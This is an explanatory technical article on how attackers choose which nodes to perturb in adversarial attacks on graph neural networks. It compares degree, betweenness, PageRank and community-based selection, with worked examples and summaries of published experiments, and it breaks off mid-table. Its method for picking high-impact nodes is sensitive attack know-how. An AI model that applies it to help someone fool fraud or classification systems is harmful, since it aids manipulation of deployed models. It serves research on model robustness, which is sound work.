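# Identifying High-Impact Nodes for Graph Attacks Using Degree, Betweenness and Community Structure

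## What do degree, betweenness and communities measure, and what counts as an attack?

An adversarial attack on a graph is a small, deliberate change to the graph that makes a machine-learning model give wrong answers about it. A graph is a set of nodes, some pairs of which are joined by edges, such as people linked by friendships, papers linked by citations, or bank accounts linked by payments. Models that learn from graphs are often used where somebody gains from a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) gave the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change how a model classifies another account that the fraudster doesn't control.

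An attacker in that position can make only a few changes and has to decide where to make them. One option is to use long-standing measures of node importance from network science. The attacker might pick the nodes with the most edges (degree), the nodes that lie on the most shortest paths (betweenness), or nodes that stand out within the graph's densely linked groups (communities). All of these can be computed from the list of edges alone. They weren't designed for neural networks, though, so a node may rank high on every one and still matter little to a model. A useful test is whether changes at high-ranking nodes do more damage than the same number of changes made at random nodes or spread evenly over the graph.

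### What a graph neural network computes

Most of these models are graph neural networks (GNNs). Each node starts with a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes it, such as which words a paper contains. In node classification, some nodes also carry a label, such as the paper's field, and the model predicts the labels of the rest. In link prediction, the model scores how likely an edge is between two nodes. A common score, given in the survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026), is the dot product of the two nodes' final vectors, scaled to a number between 0 and 1.

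An example graph has nine nodes. Nodes a, b, c and d are all directly connected to one another, and so are e, f, g and h. The ninth node, x, has one edge to d and one to e. There are no other edges, for a total of 6 + 6 + 2 = 14.

A GNN works in layers. In the simplest form, a layer replaces each node's vector with the average of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, and applies a simple non-linear function:

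$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left( W^{(l)}\, \frac{1}{d_v+1} \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} h_u^{(l)} \right)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node v at layer l, $N(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, $d_v$ is the number of neighbours, $W^{(l)}$ is the weight matrix (the same for every node) and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The sum also includes v itself, which is called a "self-loop", because otherwise a node would lose its own features at the first step.

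Suppose each node in the left group, a to d, has a single feature with value 1, each node in the right group has −1, and x has 0. Without the weights and $\sigma$, one round of averaging leaves x at (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 and a at 1, and lowers d to (4 + 0)/5 = 0.8. A second round lowers a to 0.95 and d to 0.76. The two groups are still easy to separate, and x lies exactly on the dividing line.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) from *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) is the GNN that attack papers use most often as a victim model or a stand-in for one. It keeps the self-loop but weights the edge between u and v by $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$, which depends on the degrees of both nodes, instead of taking a plain average. For x, the weight is 1/3 on its own features and $1/\sqrt{15} \approx 0.26$ on those of d and of e.

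With each additional layer, a node's output depends on nodes one step further away. With two layers, the output at x depends on all nine nodes, while the output at a depends only on a, b, c, d and x. An attacker can therefore change the prediction at one node by altering another, as long as the altered node has some message-passing influence on the first, meaning that a change in its input changes the first node's output.

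### Targets, perturbed nodes and the budget

The target node is the node whose prediction the attacker wants to make wrong, and the perturbed node is the node whose features or edges the attacker changes. Zügner and colleagues call these "targets" and "attackers". They call an attack direct if the attacker alters the target itself, and an influencer attack if the attacker alters only other nodes. Suppose a model classifies x in the left group and the attacker wants it classified in the right group. Adding an edge from x to f is a direct attack, while changing the features of d and leaving x alone is an influencer attack. The distinction is slightly less clear for edge changes, because both nodes on an edge gain or lose a neighbour. Zügner and colleagues require the attacker to control at least one of the two.

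Later papers use the terms for perturbed nodes and target nodes inconsistently. In *GAIM* (2024), an attack that looks for influential nodes, "target nodes" are the ones the attacker perturbs. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) write that a chosen subset of test nodes "are perturbed to induce misclassification", but these are the nodes whose predictions the attacker wants to make wrong. A finding about one role may not apply to the other. For example, Ngo and colleagues report that high-degree nodes are harder to mislead, but this finding about targets does not establish whether altering a high-degree node makes predictions for nearby nodes less accurate.

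*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a review, separates targeted attacks, which aim at a small set of test nodes, from untargeted attacks, which aim to lower accuracy over all test nodes. In an untargeted attack, choosing which nodes to perturb is nearly the whole problem, so if centrality helps anywhere, it should help there. In both kinds of attack, the attacker can change features, add or delete edges, or insert fake nodes and link them to real ones.

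The budget limits the changes. Write X for the table of node features and A for the adjacency matrix, in which $A_{uv}$ is 1 if u and v share an edge and 0 if not, and let X′ and A′ be the versions after the attack. Zügner and colleagues require

$$\sum_u \sum_i |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

When features are 0 or 1, flipping one feature counts the same as adding or deleting one edge. Ngo and colleagues use the same formula, but give each target node its own allowance and restore the graph before attacking the next node.

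Untargeted attacks usually have one budget for the whole graph. In some of its tests, *Structack* (Hussain, Helic and colleagues, 2021) adds edges equal to 5% of those already present. On Cora, a standard graph of scientific papers and citations, that means adding 253 edges to the existing 5,069. Budgets of one edge per target and 5% of all edges are hard to compare, and so is the damage they cause.

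An attack can stay within a small budget and still be conspicuous. Deleting the edge d–x uses one unit of the budget but splits the nine-node graph in two. Zügner and colleagues therefore allow only changes after which a statistical test detects no difference between the new degree distribution and the old one. They also require the altered features to be consistent with which features tend to occur together.

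### Before or after training, and with what knowledge

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the graph after the model has trained on the clean version but before it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the graph before the model trains on it. Zügner and colleagues consider poisoning more realistic for node classification on a single graph, because the test nodes are already present, without labels, during training. Poisoning is also harder for the attacker, who must anticipate what the model will learn from each candidate graph.

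Ngo and colleagues tested every attack as both evasion and poisoning. They attacked a trained model and checked its prediction for the target, then retrained the model on the altered graph and checked again. With one change per target on Cora, the attack of Zügner and colleagues misled a GCN on 29.6% of targets by evasion and 33.5% by poisoning. The other attacks in that test also did better by poisoning, by roughly one to five percentage points.

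Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change hurts the prediction most. A grey-box attacker, as Ngo and colleagues use the term, has the training data and labels but not the model, so the attacker trains a surrogate model, attacks it, and hopes the damage transfers. A black-box attacker has neither the parameters nor the labels.

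Papers differ considerably in what they call "black-box". *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) calls attacks through a surrogate model "transfer-based black-box", while in *JANUS* (2025) the typical black-box attacker queries the victim model and learns from its answers. *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults* (Jeon, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines degree growth, betweenness and communities to attack link prediction in a setting it calls "restricted black-box". The attacker has the full training graph, including features and timestamps, and trains a surrogate on it, but sees neither the victim's architecture nor its outputs. Ngo and colleagues would probably call this setting grey-box.

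The attacker in Hussain and colleagues has the least information. It has only the adjacency matrix, without features, labels or any information about the model. The matrix is enough to compute degree, betweenness and communities, which is the best practical argument for using them.

### Random selection and an even spread

In random selection, the attacker chooses which nodes or edges to change by chance, with the same budget as the attack under test. In uniform perturbation, the attacker spreads the budget evenly over the nodes, regardless of their importance or vulnerability. Jeon and colleagues describe earlier attacks as often "random or uniform" without defining either word. The two are easy to confuse because random selection also gives every node an equal share of the budget on average.

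Uniform perturbation and random selection look quite different in a single attack. Suppose the features are continuous and the budget is 1. On the nine-node graph, uniform perturbation shifts every node's features by 1/9, while random selection puts the whole change on one node, which is x one time in nine. Edge changes cannot be divided evenly in this way. Each change involves two nodes, so nine nodes cannot each take part in exactly one, and giving each node two would take nine changes on a graph of 14 edges. At a realistic budget, an even spread of edge changes is only approximate.

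Choosing a random edge also differs from choosing a random node. If the attacker deletes one of the 14 edges at random, the deletion touches d with probability 4/14 and x with probability 2/14. If the attacker adds one of the 22 missing edges at random, the probabilities are 4/22 for d and 6/22 for x. Random deletion therefore favours high-degree nodes and random addition favours low-degree ones, so when a paper reports beating "random", the baseline has a degree preference that depends on the operation used.

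Ngo and colleagues give every target the same budget, which spreads the effort evenly over the nodes whose predictions should fail. Each attack can still concentrate its changes on particular perturbed nodes.

### Degree, betweenness and PageRank

The degree of a node is the number of its edges, $d_v = \sum_u A_{vu}$. In the nine-node graph, d and e have degree 4, x has degree 2, and the other six nodes have degree 3. The graph has no hubs like those in real networks, where a few nodes may have hundreds of times the typical number of edges.

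Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the way between others. For each pair of other nodes s and t, let $\sigma_{st}$ be the number of shortest paths between them and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ the number of those that pass through v. Then

$$b(v) = \sum_{s<t,\; s,t \neq v} \frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}}$$

where s < t means that each pair counts once. Every path from the left group to the right runs through x, and there are 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs, so b(x) = 16. Node d lies between a, b or c on one side and x, e, f, g or h on the other, which makes 3 × 5 = 15, and e has 15 as well. The remaining six nodes score 0, because any two neighbours of a, for example, share an edge and have no need to go through a.

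So x has the fewest edges but the highest betweenness. An attacker who targets nodes in order of degree starts with d or e and reaches x last, whereas ranking by betweenness puts x first.

Published values of betweenness often differ by a constant factor. The formula in Jeon and colleagues sums over all s and t, so read literally it counts every pair twice and gives 32 and 30 instead of 16 and 15. *Betweenness Centrality* (2008) notes the need to halve the scores on undirected graphs for this reason. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) keeps the double count and divides by n(n − 1), where n is the number of nodes, which gives x a score of 32/72 ≈ 0.44. The ranking is the same under every convention. The scale matters only when betweenness is added to another quantity in a combined score, because it then affects how much weight betweenness has.

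Computing betweenness takes more work than counting edges. The standard method, from Brandes's *A Faster Algorithm for Betweenness Centrality*, runs one search outward from each node and counts shortest paths. It then works back from the farthest nodes, adding up how many destinations depend on each node it passes. Starting from a, the backward sweep credits e with 3 destinations (f, g and h), x with 4 and d with 5. The credits for x over all nine starting points add up to 32, and halving that gives 16. On an unweighted graph with n nodes and m edges, the time grows as n × m, while the fastest earlier methods grew as n³. Cora needs about 13 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. With millions of nodes the exact calculation usually takes too long, so people estimate betweenness from a sample of paths.

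PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, scores a node by where a random walker spends time. At each step the walker follows a random edge with probability β, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a node chosen at random from the whole graph:

$$PR(v) = \frac{1-\beta}{n} + \beta \sum_{u \in N(v)} \frac{PR(u)}{d_u}$$

In the nine-node graph, d and e each have a PageRank of 0.140, x has 0.076 and the others have 0.107. These values are very nearly each node's share of all edge ends (4/28, 2/28 and 3/28), and would equal it if the walker never jumped. PageRank is therefore roughly proportional to degree on an undirected graph, and the two should pick similar nodes. Some GNNs mix features using a personalised version, in which every jump returns the walker to one chosen node; Bahi gives its formula.

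| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank (β = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 16 | 0.076 |
| d, e | 4 | 15 | 0.140 |
| a, b, c, f, g, h | 3 | 0 | 0.107 |

### Communities

A community is a group of nodes with many more edges among themselves than chance would give. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains why the comparison with chance is necessary. If one merely looks for a division with few edges between the groups, the best division puts every node into a single group and leaves no edges between groups at all. Modularity instead compares the edges inside groups with the number to expect if the edges fell at random while every node kept its degree. Between nodes i and j that expected number is $d_i d_j / 2m$, and Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, write modularity as

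$$Q = \frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i,j} \left( A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m} \right) \delta(c_i, c_j)$$

where $c_i$ is the community of node i and δ is 1 if the two communities are the same and 0 otherwise. For work by hand the version in *Resolution limit in community detection* is easier. It takes one community at a time, with $l_s$ edges inside it and total degree $D_s$:

$$Q = \sum_s \left( \frac{l_s}{m} - \left( \frac{D_s}{2m} \right)^2 \right)$$

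Put x with the left group. The left community then has 7 inner edges and total degree 15, and the right one has 6 and 13, so

$$Q = \frac{7}{14} - \left(\frac{15}{28}\right)^2 + \frac{6}{14} - \left(\frac{13}{28}\right)^2 \approx 0.426$$

Put x with the right group and the two terms trade places, with the same total. As a community of its own x gives 0.421, slightly less, and the undivided graph gives 0. No other division beats 0.426. Two divisions tie for the best, then, and they differ only in where x belongs. (Anyone who checks this against the formula in Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, has to count each inner edge twice to get the same number.)

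Finding the best division of a large graph is computationally infeasible, so people use fast approximations. The Louvain algorithm, from Blondel and colleagues, starts with every node in its own community. It visits the nodes one by one and moves each to the neighbouring community that raises modularity most, until no single move helps. Then it merges every community into one node and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. The result depends on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes and on the rule for breaking ties between equally good moves. Blondel and colleagues found that the order hardly affects the final modularity. On the nine-node graph the order doesn't affect modularity at all, but the order or the tie-breaking rule determines the community of x.

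Maximizing modularity can also miss small groups in large graphs. On a ring of 30 tightly knit groups of five nodes, with single edges between neighbouring groups, modularity is highest when the groups are merged in pairs. Louvain's first round finds the natural groups, but its second round merges them.

Traag and colleagues found another weakness in Louvain. Louvain may move a bridge node out of the community that the node holds together, and the remaining nodes can stay in one community even though they are no longer connected within it. In their experiments, up to 16% of communities were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected. Their Leiden algorithm adds a step between moving and merging that splits each community into well-connected parts, then merges the nodes within each part. They prove that its communities are always connected.

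Leiden does not determine which group x belongs to, because x's community is connected either way. A different method, from Newman's paper, shows that x is evenly balanced between the two groups. It assigns each node a number whose sign gives the node's side and whose size gives the strength of its membership, so nodes with numbers near zero are borderline. On the nine-node graph, the eight group members get numbers of equal size, positive on one side and negative on the other, and x gets exactly zero.

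The tie can change which nodes and edges an attacker targets. A rule that perturbs the node with the highest betweenness in each community selects x and e if x is in the left community, and d and x if x is in the right one. A rule that deletes the edge between the communities would remove x–e in the first case and d–x in the second.

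## Why would a node's position in the graph change what a learner predicts?

A GNN's predictions depend on how much each node contributes to each output. An attacker can estimate this from the list of edges, and the resulting ranking differs from one based on connectivity, which is computed from the same list. The usual reason to expect that hubs and bridge nodes are good places to attack comes from earlier work in physics, which found that removing the hubs breaks many networks into pieces, while removing the same number of random nodes does little. But a GNN can predict correctly on a graph that is in pieces and fail on one that is fully connected.

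### Removing hubs and bridge nodes

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two model networks with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 edges each. In the first, every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, so most nodes have close to the average degree of 4. The second is scale-free, meaning the share of nodes with degree k falls roughly as $k^{-\gamma}$ for some constant γ, so most nodes have very few edges and a handful of hubs have a great many. They removed nodes at random or in order of degree and tracked the size of the largest connected cluster.

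On the scale-free network, random removal mostly detached single nodes, and the largest cluster shrank slowly. Removal by degree broke the network into small fragments once about 18% of the nodes were gone. Real networks broke apart even sooner, a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes after losing the 3% with the highest degree and a sample of the web with 325,729 pages after losing the top 6.7%. The Internet map kept a large cluster even when many nodes were removed at random.

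For the network without hubs, Albert and colleagues report a break-up at 28%, whether the nodes go at random or by degree. The figure for random removal is doubtful. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by two of the same authors, gives a formula for the fraction of nodes that must go at random before a network breaks up:

$$f_c = 1 - \frac{1}{\langle k^2 \rangle / \langle k \rangle - 1}$$

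Here ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average squared degree. The formula comes from the condition that a large cluster survives as long as a node reached along one edge has, on average, at least one other edge. For a network without hubs, the formula reduces to 1 − 1/⟨k⟩, which is 75% at an average degree of 4. For a scale-free network with γ below 3, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows, so the threshold approaches 100%. The contrast between random and targeted removal on scale-free networks therefore holds, whatever the correct figure for the other network.

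The review also shows why so few hubs are enough. The top fraction f of nodes in a scale-free network holds a fraction $f^{(\gamma-2)/(\gamma-1)}$ of all edge ends. The Internet map has γ ≈ 2.48, so its top 3% of nodes hold about a third of the edge ends, while a random 3% hold about 3%.

Holme, Kim and colleagues (2002), in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks*, ranked nodes for removal by degree and by betweenness, either fixing the ranking at the start or recalculating it after every removal. They measured the average of 1/distance over all pairs of nodes, counting disconnected pairs as zero, and scaled it to 1 for the intact network. The table gives this scaled average after they removed 1% of the nodes.

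| Network | Degree, ranked once | Betweenness, ranked once | Degree, recalculated | Betweenness, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet traffic | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Scale-free model with many triangles | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Ring with a few random shortcuts | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Scientific collaborations | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Scale-free model | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
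| Random graph | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The type of network matters much more here than the choice between degree and betweenness. Holme and colleagues did not include random removal, so their results show how the centralities compare with each other, but not how much better they are than chance.

Recalculating usually helped, and the benefit grew as the removals went on. The nine-node graph shows why. Removing x, the node with the highest betweenness, leaves two separate groups of four, and every node in them has betweenness 0. All of d's original score came from paths that ended at x or passed through it. An attacker who works down the original list removes d next and gains almost nothing.

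Betweenness outperformed degree more clearly when the attack removed edges. Holme and colleagues scored each edge either by the product of its two end nodes' degrees or by the number of shortest paths that use it. After 1% of the edges were removed, with scores recalculated, the Internet traffic network was at 0.82 under the degree score and 0.51 under betweenness. The ring with shortcuts was at 0.92 and 0.54. Edges that join two parts of a network often link nodes of modest degree, so a degree score misses them.

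Node degree and betweenness were strongly correlated in the Internet traffic network and the plain scale-free model, and less so in networks with many triangles. Where the correlation is strong, an attack on the nodes with the highest betweenness is largely an attack on hubs, so if it succeeds, the cause may be their degree. Separating the two explanations requires nodes like x, which have few edges but high betweenness.

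### Does a broken network mean wrong predictions?

Deleting x harms the connectivity of the nine-node graph at least as much as deleting any other single node, shrinking the largest connected piece from nine nodes to four. Yet the predictions improve. With the same features as before and two rounds of averaging, a ends at 0.95 and d at 0.76 with x present. Without x, both stay at exactly 1 because averaging no longer mixes in values from outside their group. The same happens on the right with the signs reversed.

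The example is easy for the learner because every node in a group has an informative feature. If half of the left group had blank features and depended on information from elsewhere, cutting the group off could do real harm. But under homophily, edges between communities often carry misleading information, and these edges give bridge nodes their high betweenness.

Another reason to doubt betweenness is that it counts shortest paths of every length, while a two-layer GNN passes information only two steps. Of the 16 pairs of nodes that x connects, only d and e are two steps apart. Six pairs are three steps apart and nine are four, so 15 of the 16 paths behind x's score are too long for a two-layer model to use. For d, 3 of the 15 paths are short enough.

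Most attacks on GNNs leave the graph connected. Adding 253 edges to Cora, as Hussain and colleagues do, cannot disconnect it, so any damage must come through the sums and averages inside the model.

### Message-passing influence as a random walk

Start with one layer of plain averaging, without weights or the non-linear function. The output at a is the average of the features of a, b, c and d, so adding 1 to the feature of d raises the output at a by 1/4. Write M for the table of all such shares:

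$$M_{ji} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{d_j + 1} & \text{if } i = j \text{ or } i \text{ and } j \text{ share an edge} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second layer averages the results of the first, so the shares multiply along a route. A change at x reaches a by only one route. Node d takes 1/5 of its first-layer value from x, and a takes 1/4 of its second-layer value from d, so x's share in a is 1/5 × 1/4 = 0.05. When there are several routes, their shares add up. A change at x reaches d through both x's own first-layer value (1/3 × 1/5) and d's (1/5 × 1/5), for a total of 0.107. Multiplying along routes and adding over them is matrix multiplication, so after L layers the influence of node i on the output at node j is $(M^L)_{ji}$.

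The same table describes a random walk. A walker at node j stays put with probability $1/(d_j+1)$ and moves to each neighbour with the same probability. $(M^L)_{ji}$ is also the probability that a walk starting at j is at i after L steps.

A real GNN has weight matrices and a non-linear function as well, usually the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. A route then carries a change only if every ReLU along it is active. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, assume that every route is active with the same probability ρ. The expected derivative of the output at j with respect to the input at i is then

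$$\mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right] = \rho \, W^{(L)} \cdots W^{(1)} \, (M^L)_{ji}$$

The weight matrices are the same for all nodes, so they scale every influence alike. Only the random-walk term differs from node to node, and it depends only on the edges.

The assumption of equal probabilities is strong, because the features decide which ReLUs are active in a trained model and nothing makes the probabilities equal. In support, Xu and colleagues drew heat maps of the influence on selected nodes in trained GCNs next to the matching random walks. The maps look alike, but a visual match on examples is modest evidence for an attacker who wants to rank thousands of nodes.

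In an untargeted attack, the relevant quantity is the total influence of node i over all outputs, $\sum_j (M^L)_{ji}$, the sum of column i of $M^L$. The shares in each output add up to 1, so the nine column sums add up to 9, and the baseline for random selection is an average column sum of 1.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Column sum, one layer | Two layers | Limit of many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
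| x | 2 | 16 | 0.733 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| d, e | 4 | 15 | 1.283 | 1.214 | 1.216 |
| a, b, c, f, g, h | 3 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.969 | 0.973 |

With two layers, d has 21% more influence than a random choice, while x, the node with the highest betweenness, has 24% less, the lowest of any node. Because d and e each average x's value with four others before passing it on, x contributes only 0.05 to each of the six group members furthest from it. Its influence is therefore low even though a change at x reaches all nine outputs and a change at d reaches only six.

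In a connected graph, a node's column sum tends to $(d_i + 1)$ divided by the average of that quantity over all nodes as layers are added. In this limit, a hub's advantage over a random node is its degree relative to the average, and does not depend on its betweenness. In the version of Cora that Hussain and colleagues use, the average degree is about 4.1, so a node with 40 edges would have about eight times the influence of an average node. With two layers, a node's influence also depends on its neighbours' degrees.

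### From influence to mistakes

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, linked the column sums to damage. Their attacker sees neither the model's parameters nor its predictions, and adds the same small vector ε to the features of each perturbed node. For each node they define the loss as the highest class score minus the score of the correct class. Write W for the product of ρ and the weight matrices, with one row for each class. Adding ε at node i then changes the loss at node j by about

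$$(M^L)_{ji}\,(W_k - W_y) \cdot \varepsilon$$

where k is the class that the model predicts for j and y is the correct one. Ma and colleagues assume that the labels, and the model's mistakes given the label, follow the same distribution at every node. The second factor then has the same expected value C everywhere, and the expected change in total loss is C times the column sum of node i. An attacker who knows only the edges can therefore rank nodes by the damage to expect. Ma and colleagues note that the score resembles PageRank, which on an undirected graph is itself close to degree.

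Homophily undermines the assumption of equal distributions. If neighbours share labels, node i mostly influences outputs of one class, and the same ε may hurt that class and help another. The loss can also rise without more mistakes. When the model classifies j correctly, k and y are the same and the expression is zero, so to first order the formula counts only nodes that the model already gets wrong. This fits the experiments of Ma and colleagues, in which stronger perturbations kept raising the loss without a matching rise in mistakes, though they attribute the mismatch to diminishing returns from adding perturbed nodes.

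Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, dealt with mistakes directly. Under the same ReLU assumption, they showed that perturbing a set of nodes S makes the model misclassify node j when

$$\sum_{i \in S} (M^L)_{ji} > \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = \frac{\text{lead of the correct class at } j}{\text{gain of the best wrong class from } \varepsilon}$$

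The left side depends on the graph. The threshold on the right depends on how confident the model is about j and how well ε suits the model, neither of which can be determined from the edges.

In the nine-node graph, suppose the attacker lowers one node's feature by 5 and the model assigns a node to the left group if its output is positive. The model then misclassifies a, b or c if the perturbed node's influence on it is at least 0.95/5 = 0.19, and d if that influence is at least 0.76/5 = 0.152. Perturbing d makes the model misclassify all four, since d's influence is 0.2375 on each of the other three and 0.257 on itself. Perturbing a has the same result, even though a's column sum is a fifth lower than d's. The extra influence of d goes to x and e, where it causes no more mistakes in the two groups. Perturbing a as well as d doesn't add any mistakes. Perturbing x leaves all eight group members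 correctly classified, because its influence on them is at most 0.107.

Finding the best set of nodes is computationally infeasible in general, even for an attacker who knows every threshold. Ma and colleagues (2021) instead treat the thresholds as random. If small positive thresholds are at least as likely as large ones, each additional node is worth less the more nodes the attacker already has, and repeatedly adding the best remaining node comes close to the optimum. This method favours nodes that influence different outputs, a difference that ranking by column sum alone ignores.

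Bridge nodes, which have high betweenness, may also be easy to misclassify, even if they are poor choices of node to perturb. The output at x is exactly 0, so any nonzero change decides its class. The output at d is 0.76, lower than the 0.95 of its neighbours, because it depends partly on x. Where communities line up with labels, a node between two of them receives conflicting information, so its classification margin is small.

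### The weight of one new edge

An attacker who adds an edge influences the target through a new neighbour, not through a hub's existing connections. Suppose the target has degree d. Under plain averaging, the new edge changes the target's next vector from the mean of d + 1 vectors to the mean of d + 2, so the new neighbour has a share of 1/(d + 2). That share is 1/3 for a target of degree 1 and 1/17 for one of degree 15.

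The number of edges needed grows with degree in the same way. In a single-layer model with features of 1 and −1, let m be the average feature of the target and its d neighbours before the attack. Adding k neighbours with feature −1 turns the output negative when k > m(d + 1). If the target and all its neighbours have feature 1, then m = 1, and the attacker needs 3 new edges for a target of degree 1 and 17 for a target of degree 15. This fits Ngo and colleagues' report that high-degree targets are harder to mislead.

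Under averaging, the new neighbour's own degree makes no difference to its share. The GCN's symmetric normalisation changes this. With a new neighbour that had degree $d_u$ before the attack, the weight of the new edge is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d+2)(d_u+2)}}$$

| Degree of target | Averaging, any new neighbour | Symmetric, new neighbour of degree 1 | Symmetric, new neighbour of degree 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
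| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.289 | 0.069 |
| 15 | 0.059 | 0.140 | 0.034 |

For a target of degree 2, a neighbour of degree 1 counts about four times as much as a neighbour of degree 50. Hussain and colleagues derive the same tendency for deeper models by dropping the non-linear function. In their formula, the influence of a node w on its neighbour u is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_w}$ times a sum over the routes between them, with each intermediate node contributing 1 divided by its degree. They conclude that high-degree nodes have less influence on their neighbours. The formula supports this if the sum is about the same for high-degree and low-degree nodes, but nodes that share many neighbours have many routes between them, which can make the sum larger.

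Symmetric normalisation multiplies the random-walk influence of i on j by $\sqrt{(d_j+1)/(d_i+1)}$. Xu and colleagues call the difference between the two schemes small, especially when the degrees of i and j are close. Near a hub the degrees are not close, and for a perturbed node with 99 edges and a neighbour with 3, the factor is 0.2. On the nine-node graph, where degrees hardly vary, the two-layer column sums change only from 1.214 to 1.098 for d and from 0.758 to 0.866 for x.

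Even under averaging, the neighbour's degree starts to matter in the second layer. The target still takes a quarter of its new vector from the neighbour, but by then the neighbour's vector is an average of its own features and those of its neighbours. For a target of degree 2 that shares no neighbours with the new node, the new node's original features have a weight of 0.146 in the target's output if that node had degree 1 before gaining the edge, and 0.067 if it had degree 50. An attacker who controls only the new node's features does better if that node has few other edges.

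### Why high degree and low degree can both be right

A hub can have more total influence on a GNN's outputs than a low-degree node, but a new edge to the hub can carry less weight. Suppose a hub is linked to 50 leaves that have no other edges, and the GNN has one layer. Under averaging, the hub supplies half of every leaf's output, so its column sum (its total weight across all nodes' outputs) is 25.0, compared with 0.52 for a leaf. Under symmetric normalisation, the sums are 4.97 and 0.60. A feature change at the hub therefore has about 48 times the total influence of the same change at a leaf under averaging, and about 8 times under symmetric normalisation. But if the attacker adds one edge from a target of degree 2, the edge's symmetric weight is 0.069 if it leads to the hub and 0.289 if it leads to a leaf.

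The budget explains the reversal. Changing one feature uses one unit of the budget at any node, but at a hub the change travels along all 50 edges. Adding an edge also uses one unit but creates only one connection, and its effect is weaker when the nodes it joins have high degrees. Experiments that alter features and experiments that add edges may therefore show the largest effects at opposite kinds of node without contradicting each other.

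Summing influence can hide this even for added edges. Suppose the attacker links a fake node to the star and the GNN has two layers of averaging. The fake node's total influence on the star is 0.49 if it is linked to the hub but only 0.28 if it is linked to a leaf. However, nearly all of the influence through the hub is spread over 50 leaves, at less than 0.01 each, while almost all of the influence through a leaf falls on that leaf. With thresholds like those in the nine-node example, linking to the hub causes no mistakes and linking to a leaf causes one.

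All of these weights assume a GNN whose shares depend on degree alone. In a model with attention, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, Xu and colleagues show that the random walk becomes biased. Its probabilities are the learned weights, which an attacker who sees only the edges cannot compute. Skip connections, which carry a node's earlier vector forward, correspond approximately to a walk that tends to stay where it is, so every neighbour has less influence. Depth also matters, because a random walk from a node in a densely connected core spreads over almost the whole core in a few steps, leaving no single node there with much influence on the output. From a node in a sparse, tree-like outer part of the graph, the walk stays among a few nodes for longer, and each of them keeps a large share.

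## Does altering high-degree or high-betweenness nodes do more damage than altering random ones?

If a GNN passes features along like a random walk, changing the features of a well-connected node should do more damage than changing those of a random node. Three papers tested this on citation graphs, with 45 comparisons in their main tables. Choosing nodes by degree did more damage than choosing them at random in all 45, reducing accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 times as much. Choosing by betweenness beat random selection in 43, often by a smaller margin. PageRank, which is close to the score that the random-walk theory recommends, did worse than random selection in 25.

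### A few ordinary accounts and one fixed change

Ma and colleagues (2020) devised the setup that the later papers follow. An attacker chooses a few nodes, then changes their features to lower a trained model's accuracy over the whole graph. The attacker cannot read the model's parameters or query it.

Their motivating example is a social network, where an attacker may control some bot accounts but will struggle to take over a celebrity's. They use degree as a stand-in for fame and cap it. In the looser version, no perturbed node may have a higher degree than the least connected node in the top 10%, and the stricter version uses the top 30%. "Choosing by degree" here therefore means taking the best-connected nodes within the cap, which excludes the largest hubs.

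The attacker may alter 1% of the nodes, which is 27 on Cora. Every chosen node gets the same change, so the selection rules differ only in which nodes they pick. The change is a vector ε that shifts 2% of the features up or down by a fixed amount λ. Ma and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN and two seven-layer versions of the jumping-knowledge network (JKNet), which combines the outputs of all its layers before it predicts. They repeated each test on 40 random splits of the data. The table gives accuracy in percent under the 10% cap, so lower means a stronger attack. The last two rows are Ma and colleagues' own methods.

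| Selection rule | Cora, GCN | Cora, JKNetConcat | Citeseer, GCN | Citeseer, JKNetConcat | Pubmed, GCN | Pubmed, JKNetConcat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Random | 81.3 | 68.8 | 71.3 | 60.8 | 82.0 | 75.9 |
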